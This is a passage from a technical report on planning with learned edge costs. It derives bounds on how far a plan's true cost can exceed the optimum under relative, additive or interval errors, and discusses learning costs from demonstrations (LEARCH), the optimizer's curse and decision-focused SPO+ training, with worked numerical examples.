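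The four-state graph from the weighted A\* example shows both errors at once. The route through A costs 6 and the route through B costs 8. If the model overestimates the edge costs through A by 20% and underestimates those through B by 20%, the routes appear to cost 7.2 and 6.4. An exact search returns the route through B and reports a factor of 1, but the true ratio is 8 / 6 = 1.33. The formula gives a bound of 1.5, and a smaller bound would not always hold. If the edge from B to G cost 5 instead of 4, the route through B would cost 9 and the model could estimate it at 7.2. The routes would then tie under ĉ, and the planner could return the route through B, which costs 1.5 times the optimum.

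| Largest error δ | True factor if w = 1 | True factor if w = 1.5 | Largest w that keeps the true factor at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.11 | 1.66 | 1.81 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.83 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 30% | 1.86 | 2.79 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 4.50 | none |

The last column shows that larger cost errors leave less of the slack that makes a bounded-suboptimal search fast. To guarantee a true factor of 2, a user can run the planner at w = 1.64 if the errors stay within 10%, but must search almost optimally if they reach 30%. Beyond 33%, even an optimal search under ĉ can't guarantee that factor.

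Any smaller ratio that the planner has certified under ĉ can replace w in the formula. This often helps, because plans tend to be much closer to optimal than w requires, as Holte and colleagues found for weighted A\*. With 20% errors, a certified ratio of 1.05 lowers the bound on true cost from 2.25 to 1.58 times optimal. The remaining factor of 1.5 comes from the errors in ĉ, so no certificate computed from ĉ alone can reduce it.

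If every learned edge cost is exactly 1.3 times the true cost, the bound does not change, because the plans keep the same order and cost ratios. More generally, if every learned cost lies between a and b times the true cost, the bound becomes w · b / a, so the errors affect it only through their relative spread, b / a. A similar ratio appears in *Learning-Based Algorithms for Graph Searching Problems* (2024), where the predictions are distances to the goal instead of edge costs. On a tree, if these predictions have a relative error of at most ε, the nodes its algorithm considers are no further from the start than (1 + ε) / (1 − ε) times the goal's distance from the start.

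### Removing one of the two errors

A planner can make one of the two limits hold exactly. Weiss and Kaminka (2022), in *Planning with Dynamically Estimated Action Costs*, assume that each estimator returns a lower and an upper bound on an action's cost. Their planner uses the lower bounds as action costs, so it never overestimates the cost of the cheapest plan. They prove that a plan that is optimal under these lower bounds costs at most C\* times the ratio of the plan's total upper bound to its total lower bound. If the lower bounds along the returned plan add up to 40 and the upper bounds to 60, the plan costs at most 1.5 times the optimum, however uncertain the costs of actions outside the plan are. They warn that neural networks and other statistical estimators may not provide strict bounds. A developer can use a measure such as the standard deviation instead, but the guarantee is then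 only approximate.

The other option is to find the exact cost of every edge on the returned plan. *Lazy Incremental Search for Efficient Replanning with Bounded Suboptimality Guarantees* (Lim, Ghanei and colleagues, 2022) does this for robots, where finding the true cost of a movement can require many collision checks. The planner starts with quick estimates that are at most ε₁ times the true costs. It finds a plan within a factor ε₂ of the best under the current edge costs, checks the edges on that plan, replaces their estimates with true costs and searches again. It returns a plan only after checking every edge on it. Only overestimates on the optimal plan can then affect the bound, so the returned plan costs at most ε₁ · ε₂ times the optimum.

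On the four-state graph, a planner with w = 1 would first choose the route through B, which has an estimated cost of 6.4. After checking that route's edges, the planner would raise the estimate to 8 and switch to the route through A, estimated at 7.2. It would then check that route, find that its true cost is 6, and return it. In general, with 20% errors and w = 1.5, checking edges this way lowers the guaranteed factor from 2.25 to 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8.

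Lim and colleagues illustrate the method on a two-dimensional map with ε₁ = ε₂ = 1.2, which allows a plan up to 1.44 times the shortest possible length. The first plan had length 0.956, and the shortest possible was 0.924. An opening then appeared in an obstacle and reduced the shortest length to 0.84. The old plan was now 1.14 times the shortest length, still within the limit, so the planner kept it without checking any more edges.

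### Errors of a fixed amount per edge

A percentage limit doesn't suit every model. A travel-time model may be off by up to half a minute on any road, which is a small error on a long road and a large one on a short road. Let β(e) be the largest possible error on edge e, called its error radius, and let β(P) be the sum of the radii along a plan P. Then

c(P) ≤ ĉ(P) + β(P) ≤ w · ĉ(Q) + β(P) ≤ w · C\* + w · β(Q) + β(P).

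The planner's factor w multiplies the errors on the cheapest plan but not the errors on the returned plan. In the four-state example, the errors add up to 1.2 on the route through A and 1.6 on the route through B. With w = 1, the limit is 6 + 1.2 + 1.6 = 8.8, slightly below the 9 given by the percentage formula.

Matsypura, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Learning Shortest Paths When Data is Scarce*, prove the case w = 1. They study road networks where a simulator supplies plenty of biased travel times but real measurements are scarce. After correcting the simulator's estimates, they run a standard shortest-path algorithm on the corrected values. They show that the regret, the true cost of the returned plan minus the lowest true cost of any plan, is at most β(Q) + β(P). Their model defines a road's cost as its mean travel time, so the result limits a route's average cost over many trips, and a single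 trip can still take longer.

The limit on regret grows with the number of edges. If every radius is 0.5 and the returned and optimal plans have ten edges each, an exact search can have a regret of up to 10. With 100 edges each, the limit is 100. The limit may not grow relative to plan cost, since longer plans usually cost more. It is largest relative to plan cost when the returned plan consists of many low-cost edges.

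Suppose the cheapest plan has ten edges costing 5 each, and another plan has 100 edges costing 1 each. Their true costs are 50 and 100. If the model overestimates each edge of the first plan by 0.5 and underestimates each edge of the second by 0.5, the plans appear to cost 55 and 50. An exact search then returns the second plan, whose true cost is twice the optimum, even though no edge estimate is off by more than 0.5.

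Matsypura and colleagues also give a simpler limit of 2 · β̄ · L, where β̄ is the largest radius and L is the number of edges in the longest route that visits no place twice. This limit can be computed without knowing either plan, but it can be very loose. On a map with 10,000 junctions, L could be as high as 9,999, so a radius of 0.1 minutes on every edge would give a limit of about 2,000 minutes. If each plan has 50 edges, the radii along both plans add up to only 10 minutes.

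For an exact search, the sum of the radii is a looser bound than necessary when the two plans overlap. An error on a shared edge changes the cost of both plans by the same amount, so it can't affect which plan appears to have the lower cost. For example, suppose two routes share 30 motorway edges and differ in three edges each, and every radius is 0.5. Summing the radii over both routes gives a bound of 33, but counting only the six edges that differ shows that the regret is at most 3. When w is above 1, errors on shared edges cancel only in part, because w multiplies the cost of the lowest-cost plan but not the cost of the returned plan.

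### Which cost the heuristic must underestimate

Everything so far assumes that the planner achieves its factor under ĉ. For weighted A\* and focal search, the standard proof of this requires a heuristic that is admissible for ĉ, and one that is admissible for the true costs may not be. In the four-state graph, h is 4 at A, the true cost of the edge from A to G. If the model predicts a cost of 3.2 for that edge, h overestimates the remaining cost under ĉ.

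In road navigation, a practical solution is to compute the heuristic from free-flow travel times, which apply when there is no traffic, while the search adds up live or predicted times. Strasser and Zeitz (2019) do this in *A Fast and Tight Heuristic for A\* in Road Networks*. The heuristic is consistent for the search as long as the time the search uses for each road is at least the shortest free-flow time between its ends. Strasser and Zeitz assume that traffic can only slow vehicles down, and they removed any speeds faster than free flow from their data.

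A developer can enforce the same condition on a learned model by raising any predicted cost that is below the free-flow time to that time. If the true cost is never below the free-flow time, each such correction brings the predicted cost closer to the true cost.

A heuristic based on such a minimum is safe, but the search slows down as actual costs rise above it. On a map of Germany with 16 million nodes, Strasser and Zeitz's search took 0.6 milliseconds on average when the edge costs were the free-flow times. With live traffic, the best routes took 15% longer than the heuristic's estimate, and the average search time rose to 127 milliseconds. When the search had to avoid highways, the gap was 42% and the average search time was 343 milliseconds. Even then, it was five times faster than Dijkstra's algorithm, which uses no heuristic.

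If no natural minimum is available but δ is known, the planner can multiply a heuristic that is admissible for c by 1 − δ. Every remaining path costs at least 1 − δ times as much under ĉ as under c, so the reduced heuristic is admissible for ĉ. If the original heuristic was consistent for c, the reduced one is also consistent for ĉ, and weighted A\* can skip re-expansions. Without this correction, the heuristic can be both inadmissible and inconsistent for ĉ. Sakaue and Oki measure inconsistency against the edge costs that the search uses, which gives the underestimated edge from A to G an inconsistency of 0.8.

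### A tighter factor for weighted A*

A planner could also use the heuristic for c unchanged. The result for learned heuristics would then give a factor of w / (1 − δ) under ĉ, and converting this to true costs would give w(1 + δ) / (1 − δ)², or 2.81 in the running example. This bound is looser than necessary because it counts some errors twice. For weighted A\* with re-expansions, a direct proof gives a factor of 1.875. The proof was derived for this report by adapting the usual argument for A\* and is not a published theorem.

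1. Suppose the planner selects a goal and returns plan P. At that moment, OPEN contains a state n on Q whose g is at most the learned cost of Q up to n. This holds for any path to the goal, because each time the planner expands a state on the path, it gives the next state a g no higher than the learned cost of reaching it that way, and it acts on every later improvement.
2. The planner selected the goal ahead of n, so ĉ(P) ≤ g(n) + w · h(n).
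3. Let x be the true cost of Q up to n and y the true cost of the rest, so x + y = C\*. The model overprices by at most a factor of 1 + δ, which gives g(n) ≤ (1 + δ) · x. Since h is admissible for c, h(n) ≤ y.
4. Therefore ĉ(P) ≤ (1 + δ) · x + w · y, which is at most C\* times the larger of 1 + δ and w.
5. The model underprices P by at most a factor of 1 − δ, so c(P) ≤ ĉ(P) / (1 − δ).

Together, these steps give

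c(P) ≤ max(w, 1 + δ) / (1 − δ) · C\*.

With w = 1.5 and δ = 0.2, this bound is 1.5 / 0.8 = 1.875. It is lower than 2.25 because overestimated edge costs affect only the part of Q that the search has covered, while the weight affects only the part that remains, so the two factors never multiply. Any weight up to 1 + δ gives the same guarantee as w = 1, so with 20% errors a user can raise w to 1.2 and keep the factor of 1.5.

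Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound for learned heuristics depends on re-expansions to remove any error in g. With learned edge costs, re-expansions still find the lowest learned g, but that value can differ from the path's true cost.

The tighter factor doesn't extend to focal search, which can return any plan whose learned cost is at most w · f_min. When h is admissible for c, f_min is at most (1 + δ) · C\* by the argument in steps 1 and 3. The true factor for focal search is therefore w(1 + δ) / (1 − δ), or 2.25 again, so focal search can use the original heuristic and keep the general formula's guarantee.

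### Prices close to zero

The percentage formula gives a very loose bound if the model predicts a cost close to zero for an edge on the returned plan. Suppose the four-state graph also has a direct road from S to G that costs 100, and the model predicts 1. An exact search returns this road and reports a factor of 1, but the true ratio is 100 / 6, or almost 17. To cover this edge, δ would have to be 0.99, and the formula would then allow a ratio of 199. The additive form gives a tighter bound here. If the predictions for the other edges are exact, the only nonzero radius is 99, and the plan's true cost is at most 6 + 99 = 105.

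Underestimating an edge's cost by a large percentage does little harm when the true cost is small. If an edge costs 0.1 and the model predicts zero, the error is 100%, but the regret rises by at most 0.1.

Very low learned costs can also keep A\* from stopping, since the proof that it stops requires every edge cost to be at least some fixed positive number. An ordinary regression model can even predict negative costs. When it does, Matsypura and colleagues switch from Dijkstra's algorithm to the Bellman–Ford algorithm, which can handle them. But if a loop has a negative total cost, each trip around it lowers the cost of the plan, so no minimum-cost plan exists. Setting a positive minimum for the learned costs prevents both problems, and if the true costs never fall below that minimum, it also limits how much the model underestimates them.

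### Missing cost terms

A model can predict its target perfectly and still give the wrong cost. Weiss and Kaminka contrast a standard transport benchmark, which bases the cost of driving on road length, with a truck-fleet company that reportedly also considers the weight and volume of the freight, driving time, carbon emissions and insurance. A planner that uses only road length can prove that its route is the shortest, but this doesn't limit how much more the route costs than the cheapest one.

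Suppose the model predicts driving time exactly in the four-state graph, but the edge from A to G also carries a toll equivalent to 20 units of time. The route through A then costs 26 instead of 6, but an exact search still returns it instead of the route that costs 8, giving a true ratio of 3.25. Testing the model against recorded driving times would show no error, because the records also leave out the toll.

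A weaker bound still holds if the missing term adds between 0 and ρ times the predicted cost to each edge. The true factor is then at most w(1 + ρ). For example, a missing term of up to 10% of driving time would raise a factor of 1.5 to 1.65. The toll in the example is five times the driving time on its edge, so the formula would allow a factor of 6 even with w = 1.

Some costs depend on more than one edge. The time a left turn takes depends on the roads before and after the junction, so even a more accurate model of each road's cost can't represent it. Strasser and Zeitz handle this by changing the graph so that each state is a road segment and each edge is a move from one segment to the next.

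### Missing actions

A planner also can't compare its plan with one that uses an action missing from the graph. If a direct road from S to G costs 1 but isn't on the map, an exact search returns the route that costs 6. Even if all the learned costs are exact, so that δ is 0 and the formula gives a factor of 1, the true ratio is 6. Leaving the road out has the same effect as giving it an infinite learned cost.

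Lim and colleagues state their guarantee for the current graph. In their example, the opening reduced the length of the shortest path from 0.924 to 0.84. A planner that had not detected the opening would still have reported the old path as optimal, although it was now 10% longer than necessary. Their graphs may also contain only a sample of the robot's possible positions, so a denser sample can reveal shorter paths even if the surroundings have not changed.

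The opposite mistake is to include an impossible action, such as a forbidden turn. Its true cost is infinite, so if the returned plan depends on it, no finite factor bounds the plan's true cost, and the plan fails during execution. The planner can catch this mistake by checking the returned plan, but it can't detect a missing action that way.

Even if the map is incomplete, a lower bound that does not depend on the graph can limit how much longer a route is than the shortest one. If the straight-line distance from S to G is 5 kilometres, no route between them, mapped or unmapped, can be shorter than that, so a route with a measured length of 6 kilometres is at most 1.2 times as long as the shortest.

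## How costs are learned, and why low average error is not enough

The bounds in the previous section assume a known limit on the error of every edge cost, which ordinary training doesn't provide. Developers usually learn costs either from routes that an expert chose or from records of what actions actually cost. In both cases, training reduces the average loss over the data. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest learned cost, so it is more likely to choose a plan whose cost is underestimated.

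### Learning from an expert's routes

Sometimes people can't write the costs down but can still show what a good plan looks like. An off-road driver can mark a sensible route on a satellite photograph without being able to say how many metres of gravel are worth one metre of mud. Early systems copied such decisions directly. ALVINN, a neural network from 1989, predicted a steering angle from an image of the road ahead. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, object that this approach considers only the current moment. Even a classifier that nearly always agrees with the expert can choose a series of actions that never reaches a distant goal.

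The alternative is to learn costs that make the expert's route the cheapest one, and then to give those costs to a planner. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, did this by learning a mapping from features of the terrain, such as slope or colour, to cost. LEARCH, a later method from the same line of work, also handles nonlinear cost functions. It starts with a cost of 1 everywhere and repeats these steps:

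1. Compute the cost of every edge from its features.
2. Subtract a handicap from each edge that is not on the expert's route, and find the cheapest route under the reduced costs.
3. Mark each edge on that route +1 and each edge on the expert's route −1.
4. Fit a regression model that predicts the marks from the features.
5. Add a small multiple of the model's output to the logarithm of the cost function.

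Working with logarithms keeps every cost positive, which planners such as A\* need. Edges on both routes receive both marks, which cancel out.

Suppose an expert drives along six cells of road instead of crossing four cells of grass. The handicap is 1 per cell, and each round multiplies the cost of grass by 1.5 and divides the cost of road by 1.5.

| Round | Road cell | Grass cell | Road route | Grass route | Grass route after handicap |
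|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| After 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| After 2 | 0.44 | 2.25 | 2.67 | 9 | 5 |

After one round, the road route is already cheaper, but the handicap forces a second round. Training stops changing the costs once the expert's route E satisfies

ĉ(E) ≤ ĉ(P) − loss(P)

for every other route P, where loss(P) is the sum of the handicaps along P. Routes that differ more from the expert's must therefore look worse by a larger margin. If no cost function achieves this on every map, the method minimises the average violation. On any one map, the violation is an upper limit on the loss of the planned route. With a handicap of 1 per edge, a violation of 3 means that at most three edges of the planned route are not on the expert's. This limits how far the planner departs from the expert, but not how much the route really costs.

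Ratliff and colleagues compared two versions on satellite images, using only blurred copies of the grey image as features. The original linear method learned costs that varied so little that the planner just minimised distance. The version based on logarithms reproduced the expert's behaviour on a separate test area after six rounds.

### What the expert's routes leave open

Many different cost functions can explain the same routes. For example, if every edge costs zero, every route is optimal, including the expert's. The margin rules out this solution but doesn't identify the true cost function among those that remain.

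In the example, the expert's choice shows only that a grass cell costs at least 1.5 times as much as a road cell. LEARCH learned a ratio of about 5.1, a value that depends on the handicap and the step size. Suppose the true ratio is 1.6, and on a new map the planner must choose between 20 road cells and four grass cells. The learned costs of these routes are 8.9 and 9.0, so it takes the road. If the true cost of a road cell is 1, the road route costs 20 and the grass route costs 6.4, so the returned plan costs 3.1 times as much as the best one.

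Demonstrations that put an upper limit on the ratio narrow the range. If the expert elsewhere crosses four grass cells to avoid 12 road cells, the ratio can be at most 3. A developer could then set the ratio to 2.12, which is within a factor of 1.41 of every value between 1.5 and 3. By the formula for relative spread in the previous section, the true factor would be at most 1.41 · w. This bound assumes that the expert always picks an optimal route and that the terrain has only two kinds of cell. If the expert's routes can cost up to 5% more than the best ones, the range widens to between 1.43 and 3.15.

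Some of the remaining freedom is harmless, since scaling all edge costs equally leaves the factor w unchanged. But adding the same amount to every edge can let the planner return a plan whose true cost is more than w times the optimum. On a grid where the agent can only move right or down, all routes between two corners have the same number of steps, so demonstrations can't show whether such a constant has been added. Suppose two ten-step routes cost 10 and 20. Adding 5 to every step raises these to 60 and 70, so a planner with w = 1.2 may return the second route, whose true cost is twice that of the first. When routes differ in length, the constant can even reverse their order. A plan with two edges costing 5 each is worse than one with six edges costing 1 each, but adding 2 to every edge makes it look better, with a total of 14 instead of 18.

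People also give demonstrations that no cost function can explain. A driver may keep unusually far from an obstacle on an open field of grass. All the grass has the same features, so a shorter route closer to the obstacle is cheaper at any positive cost. LEARCH then gets more −1 marks than +1 marks in every round and keeps lowering the cost of grass towards zero, where the percentage bound on true cost becomes nearly useless. One remedy is to divide the marks on each route by the route's length, so that the two sets cancel. Ratliff and colleagues also describe a version that accepts any route within a corridor around the expert's, which makes training less sensitive to small mistakes.

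### Learning from measured costs

If each trip leaves a record of its time or fuel, a regression model can learn edge costs directly. The usual method, least squares, minimises the average squared error of the predictions. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the prediction for an edge approaches its mean cost under the given conditions. This mean is the right quantity for minimising expected cost, because a plan's expected cost is the sum of its edges' mean costs, even if those costs are correlated.

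Real records rarely cover every edge. Matsypura and colleagues fill the gaps with a simulator and estimate how far it is wrong on each road. For road e, let y_e be the measured mean minus the simulated mean. Their method picks corrections b_e that minimise

Σ u_e · (b_e − y_e)² + λ · Σ s(e, e′) · (b_e − b_e′)²,

where the second sum runs over pairs of roads. The weight u_e is larger for roads with more reliable measurements and zero for roads with none. The number s(e, e′) says how similar two roads are, so the second term favours similar corrections on similar roads.

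Suppose two similar roads have simulated times of 10 and 20 minutes. Measurements on the first road average 12 minutes, and the second has no measurements. The best correction is 2 minutes for both roads, so the estimate for the second road is 22 minutes. If measurements on the second road had matched its simulated time, then with all weights equal to 1, the best corrections would be 1.33 minutes for the first road and 0.67 minutes for the second.

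The method had the lowest error among four estimators on two real traffic networks, and the routes it chose were also better overall. Afternoon data stood in for the real world and morning data for the simulator, and half of the edges had no real-world measurements. The edge costs were recorded speeds, not travel times, so a lowest-cost route in this test is not a fastest route. The estimation error was the root mean squared error, an average over the network that can be low even when the planner chooses a terrible route.

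### One bad estimate among 1,001 routes

Suppose there are 1,001 routes to a goal. A thousand of them cost 10, and the model predicts exactly 10 for each. The last one costs 1,000, and the model predicts 9. The mean absolute error is 991 / 1,001, or about 0.99, which looks acceptable when nearly all the routes cost 10. An exact planner returns the last route because it has the lowest learned cost, even though its true cost is 100 times the optimum.

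Other common checks may not help. The median error is zero, and a developer who tests 100 routes at random has a 90% chance of missing the bad one. The root mean squared error is about 31, which would reveal the problem, but only if the test set includes the bad route. The mean error also doesn't distinguish a harmful underestimate from a harmless overestimate of the same size. If the model had predicted 1,991 for the last route, the mean error would still be 0.99, but the planner would have ignored that route and chosen one with a cost of 10.

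The slack in a bounded-suboptimal search doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. With w = 1.1, the limit is 9.9, so the bad route is still the only one the planner can return. With w = 1.2, the limit rises to 10.8 and every route qualifies, but a rule that prefers low learned costs would pick the bad one anyway. (An agent that chose among the 1,001 routes at random would usually pay 10.)

If N routes have a mean absolute error of m, a single route can be wrong by up to N · m. The number of routes grows very quickly with the size of the map. A grid that requires ten moves right and ten moves down has 184,756 routes, so with a mean error of 0.01, one of them could be wrong by more than 1,800. Averaging over edges lowers the largest possible single error, because there are far fewer edges than routes. But on a map with 10,000 edges and a mean error of 0.1, one edge could still be wrong by 1,000,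 and that edge may lie on many routes.

### The optimizer's curse

The model in the last example makes one huge mistake, but small, unbiased errors can also mislead a planner. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the best estimate will on average turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased, because options whose errors make them look better than they are are more likely to be picked.

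Suppose 100 routes all cost 10, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each prediction is 10 on average, but the lowest of the 100 is about 7.5 on average. The gap grows slowly with the number of routes.

| Number of routes | Average of the lowest prediction | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.15 | 10 |
| 10 | 8.46 | 10 |
| 30 | 7.96 | 10 |
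| 100 | 7.49 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 6.76 | 10 |

Real routes share edges, so their errors overlap and the effect is usually smaller than in this table.

Every route costs 10, so the planner's choice has zero regret, but the cost it reports is too low. A user with a budget of 8 would accept the plan and then overspend. Routes rarely cost exactly the same, and when some are clearly better, an underestimate is less likely to determine which one the planner chooses. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the average disappointment for three options whose true values are equally spaced, again with errors of standard deviation 1.

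| Spacing between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original article understated the effect because of an error in its simulation. It reported a disappointment of 0.22 for a spacing of 1.

The curse leads to bad decisions when the model predicts the costs of some routes more accurately than others. Suppose the best route costs 10 and the model predicts this exactly, while less familiar routes cost 12 each and their predictions have errors of standard deviation 1. With ten unfamiliar routes, there is a 21% chance that at least one appears to cost less than 10. With 100, the chance is 90%, so the planner usually picks a route that costs 12. Considering more alternatives makes the planner's choice worse, even though the predictions are no less accurate.

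The average disappointment also limits the average cost of the plan. Let P be the returned plan, Q the cheapest plan under the true costs, and D the disappointment c(P) − ĉ(P). The planner's guarantee gives

c(P) = ĉ(P) + D ≤ w · ĉ(Q) + D.

Q doesn't depend on the predictions, so if they are unbiased, ĉ(Q) averages C\*. The plan's true cost therefore averages at most w · C\* plus the average disappointment, D. A developer can estimate D by comparing predicted and actual costs on plans the planner chose. The same comparison on randomly picked routes would show an average difference of zero, so it would not detect the curse.

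Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each predicted cost towards the cost expected before seeing the prediction. If route costs vary around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the prediction errors have the same standard deviation, the correction halves the distance to 10, so a prediction of 7.5 becomes 8.75. The correction leaves the order of the routes unchanged when they all have the same expected cost and equally reliable predictions, but it can change the order when reliability differs. If the unfamiliar routes in the last example have an expected cost of 12 with a standard deviation of 1, an erroneously low prediction of 9.5 becomes 10.75, and the planner correctly chooses the familiar route at 10. The developer has to know roughly how costs and errors vary, because a wrong assumption about either leads to a wrong correction.

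### Planning beyond the training data

Developers usually measure a model's error on records held back from training. Those records cover only routes people have driven, and a planner may choose others. Suppose delivery drivers have logged 10,000 trips on a main road that takes 20 minutes, and none on a forest track that takes 60. The model estimates times from distance and predicts 15 minutes for the track. Its error on the held-back trips may be almost zero, because they are all on the main road, but the planner sends the next van down the track, which takes three times as long.

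The damage depends on how much the planner's choices differ from the data. If the planner uses every edge at most k times as often as it appears in the records, its average error per edge is at most k times the measured average. Suppose gravel roads make up 1% of the recorded driving but half of the planned driving. Then k is 50, and a measured average error of 0.1 minutes per road allows an average error of up to 5 minutes on the roads the planner uses. If the planner uses an edge with no records, k is infinite and the measured error sets no limit.

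Recording the planner's own trips helps correct underestimates but not overestimates. After the first slow trip, the developer can retrain the model with the true time for the track. The planner then takes another underestimated road, so a map with many such roads may need many slow trips. Overestimates can last indefinitely. If the model predicts 25 minutes for a shortcut that takes 10, the planner never uses the shortcut and so never records its true time.

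LEARCH has some protection against this because it runs the planner in every round of training. If the current costs lead the planner across a swamp that the expert avoided, the swamp's cells receive +1 marks and their costs rise. But this works only on the training maps. A kind of terrain that first appears on a new map gets whatever cost the regression model assigns to it.

### Training for the decision

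Since a low prediction error doesn't ensure a good plan, one could train the model on the quality of its plans directly. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, define a loss for this purpose, the SPO loss. For a problem with true costs c and predictions ĉ, it is the regret of planning with ĉ:

SPO(ĉ, c) = c(P) − C\*,

where P is the cheapest plan under ĉ. If several plans tie for cheapest, the loss counts the one with the highest true cost. Without this rule, a model could predict zero for every edge, which makes all plans tie, and claim credit for the best of them.

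Their first illustration has two edges from start to goal and 20 observations of a single feature x, and the edge costs are nonlinear in x. The model predicts each edge's cost with a straight line. The least-squares lines follow the data closely but cross at the wrong value of x, so the planner takes the wrong edge for a range of x. The lines trained on regret fit the data very poorly, but they cross between 0.8 and 0.9, where the best choice changes, so the planner has no regret on any of the 20 observations.

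A smaller example shows the trade-off. Edge 1 always costs 5, and every model predicts this correctly. The cost of edge 2 depends on x, and the table shows three straight-line predictions of it.

| x | True cost of edge 2 | Least squares | Zero-regret line | Wide-margin line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 5.5 | 8 |

The least-squares fit has the smallest total squared error, 6 compared with 30.75 for the zero-regret line, but at x = 1 it leads the planner to choose an edge with cost 5 over one with cost 4. With the zero-regret line, an exact planner always chooses the lower-cost edge.

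With the zero-regret line, a bounded-suboptimal planner can still return a plan that costs more than w times the optimum. At x = 2, the edges appear to cost 5 and 5.5. With w = 1.2, the planner may return edge 2, whose true cost of 11 is 2.2 times the optimum. With the least-squares predictions, edge 2 appears to cost 10 and is outside the limit. The SPO loss measures only the plan that is cheapest under ĉ, so training on it doesn't limit the true cost of the other plans that w allows.

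The SPO loss is also hard to minimise. A tiny change in one prediction can switch the planner to another route and make the loss jump, while most changes have no effect at all. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on an upper bound called the SPO+ loss, which is convex and so has no misleading local minima when the model is linear. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) still uses it for the same reason. In the notation used here, it is

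SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over all plans R of [ c(R) − C\* + 2 · (ĉ(Q) − ĉ(R)) ],

where Q is again the cheapest plan under the true costs. At x = 1, least squares predicts 5 for edge 1 and 6 for edge 2, so the SPO+ loss is (5 − 4) + 2 · (6 − 5) = 3, compared with a true regret of 1.

The SPO+ loss is zero only if every plan's predicted cost exceeds that of Q by at least half the difference in their true costs. This is the margin condition from maximum margin planning, with half of the true regret in place of the handicap. As in maximum margin planning, the training step lowers the predicted costs along Q and raises them along a competing plan, here the cheapest under 2ĉ − c. In the table, the wide-margin line has an SPO+ loss of zero at all three points. The zero-regret line has a loss of 5 at x = 2, where its margin is much too small.

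This margin also gives a limit for bounded-suboptimal planning. If the planner returns R with ĉ(R) ≤ w · ĉ(Q), rearranging the definition gives

c(R) − C\* ≤ SPO+(ĉ, c) + 2(w − 1) · ĉ(Q).

With an exact planner, the second term is zero. With w = 1.2 and the zero-regret line at x = 2, the limit is 5 + 0.4 · 5 = 7, and the true regret of edge 2 is 6. The planner can't compute this limit for a new problem, because the SPO+ loss depends on the true costs. But a developer who plans to use a factor above 1 has a reason to prefer SPO+ to plain regret.

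If the model can represent the true mean costs and has unlimited data, least squares is enough, because it predicts those means and an exact planner that uses them minimises expected cost. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ leads to the same predictions if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric around its mean and the mean costs have a single best plan. Training for the decision helps mainly when the model is too simple for the data. In the same paper's shortest-path experiments, the advantage of SPO+ grew as the linear model fit the true costs less well, and a linear model trained with SPO+ beat random forests, a much more flexible method.

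The symmetry condition matters for costs such as travel times, which may include rare but very long delays. In one counterexample, an agent can take or leave each of two actions. Occasional large costs give each action an average cost of 2, so the agent should take neither. Minimising the average SPO+ loss gives both actions a predicted cost of zero, so all four combinations have the same predicted cost.

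Even successful training controls only the average regret. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) gives the first results on how many training problems SPO+ needs to bring average regret on new problems close to its minimum. Like the training bounds for learned heuristics, these results apply to the average over the training distribution and don't limit the regret of any one plan.

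## Computing a bound from cost intervals and measurements

A low average error doesn't limit the error on any one edge, so a bound on a plan's true cost needs other information. Sometimes a range is available for each edge cost. For instance, a road's length and speed limit give a shortest possible travel time, and a query to an online traffic service can narrow the range. If every edge has a range, the planner can compute a suboptimality factor that holds for the true costs.

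### Edges with a lower and an upper limit

Weiss, Felner and Kaminka (2023), in *Tightest Admissible Shortest Path*, study graphs whose true edge costs nobody can observe. Each edge e has a true cost c(e) and one or more estimators, each of which returns a lower limit l(e) and an upper limit u(e) with l(e) ≤ c(e) ≤ u(e). Slower estimators return narrower ranges. A plan's lower and upper limits are the sums of its edges' lower and upper limits.

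Let L\* be the smallest lower limit of any plan and U\* the smallest upper limit of any plan, both computed from the narrowest ranges available. The two may belong to different plans. If Q is the cheapest plan under the true costs, then L\* ≤ l(Q) ≤ c(Q) = C\*, so L\* is a lower bound on the optimal cost. For any plan P it follows that

c(P) ≤ u(P) = (u(P) / L\*) · L\* ≤ (u(P) / L\*) · C\*.

This proves a factor of u(P) / L\* for P. L\* is the same for every plan, so the factor is smallest for the plan with the smallest upper limit, where it equals U\* / L\*. If L\* is zero and U\* is not, this argument gives no finite factor.

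The paper's example has a start S, two other states A and B, and two goals, G and H.

| Edge | First estimate | Second estimate | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 4 to 4 | none | 4 |
| S to B | 2 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 4 |
| A to G | 1 to 10 | 4 to 6 | 5 |
| B to A | 2 to 3 | 3 to 3 | 3 |
| B to G | 4 to 6 | none | 6 |
| B to H | 7 to 9 | 7 to 8 | 7 |

Adding up the narrowest ranges gives the limits of the four plans.

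| Plan | Lower limit | Upper limit | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, G | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| S, B, G | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| S, B, H | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| S, B, A, G | 10 | 14 | 12 |

Here L\* is 7 and U\* is 10, so the planner returns S, A, G with a proven factor of 10/7, or about 1.43. This plan is optimal, with a true cost of 9, but the limits aren't enough to prove this because they also allow S, A, G to cost 10 while S, B, G costs 7.

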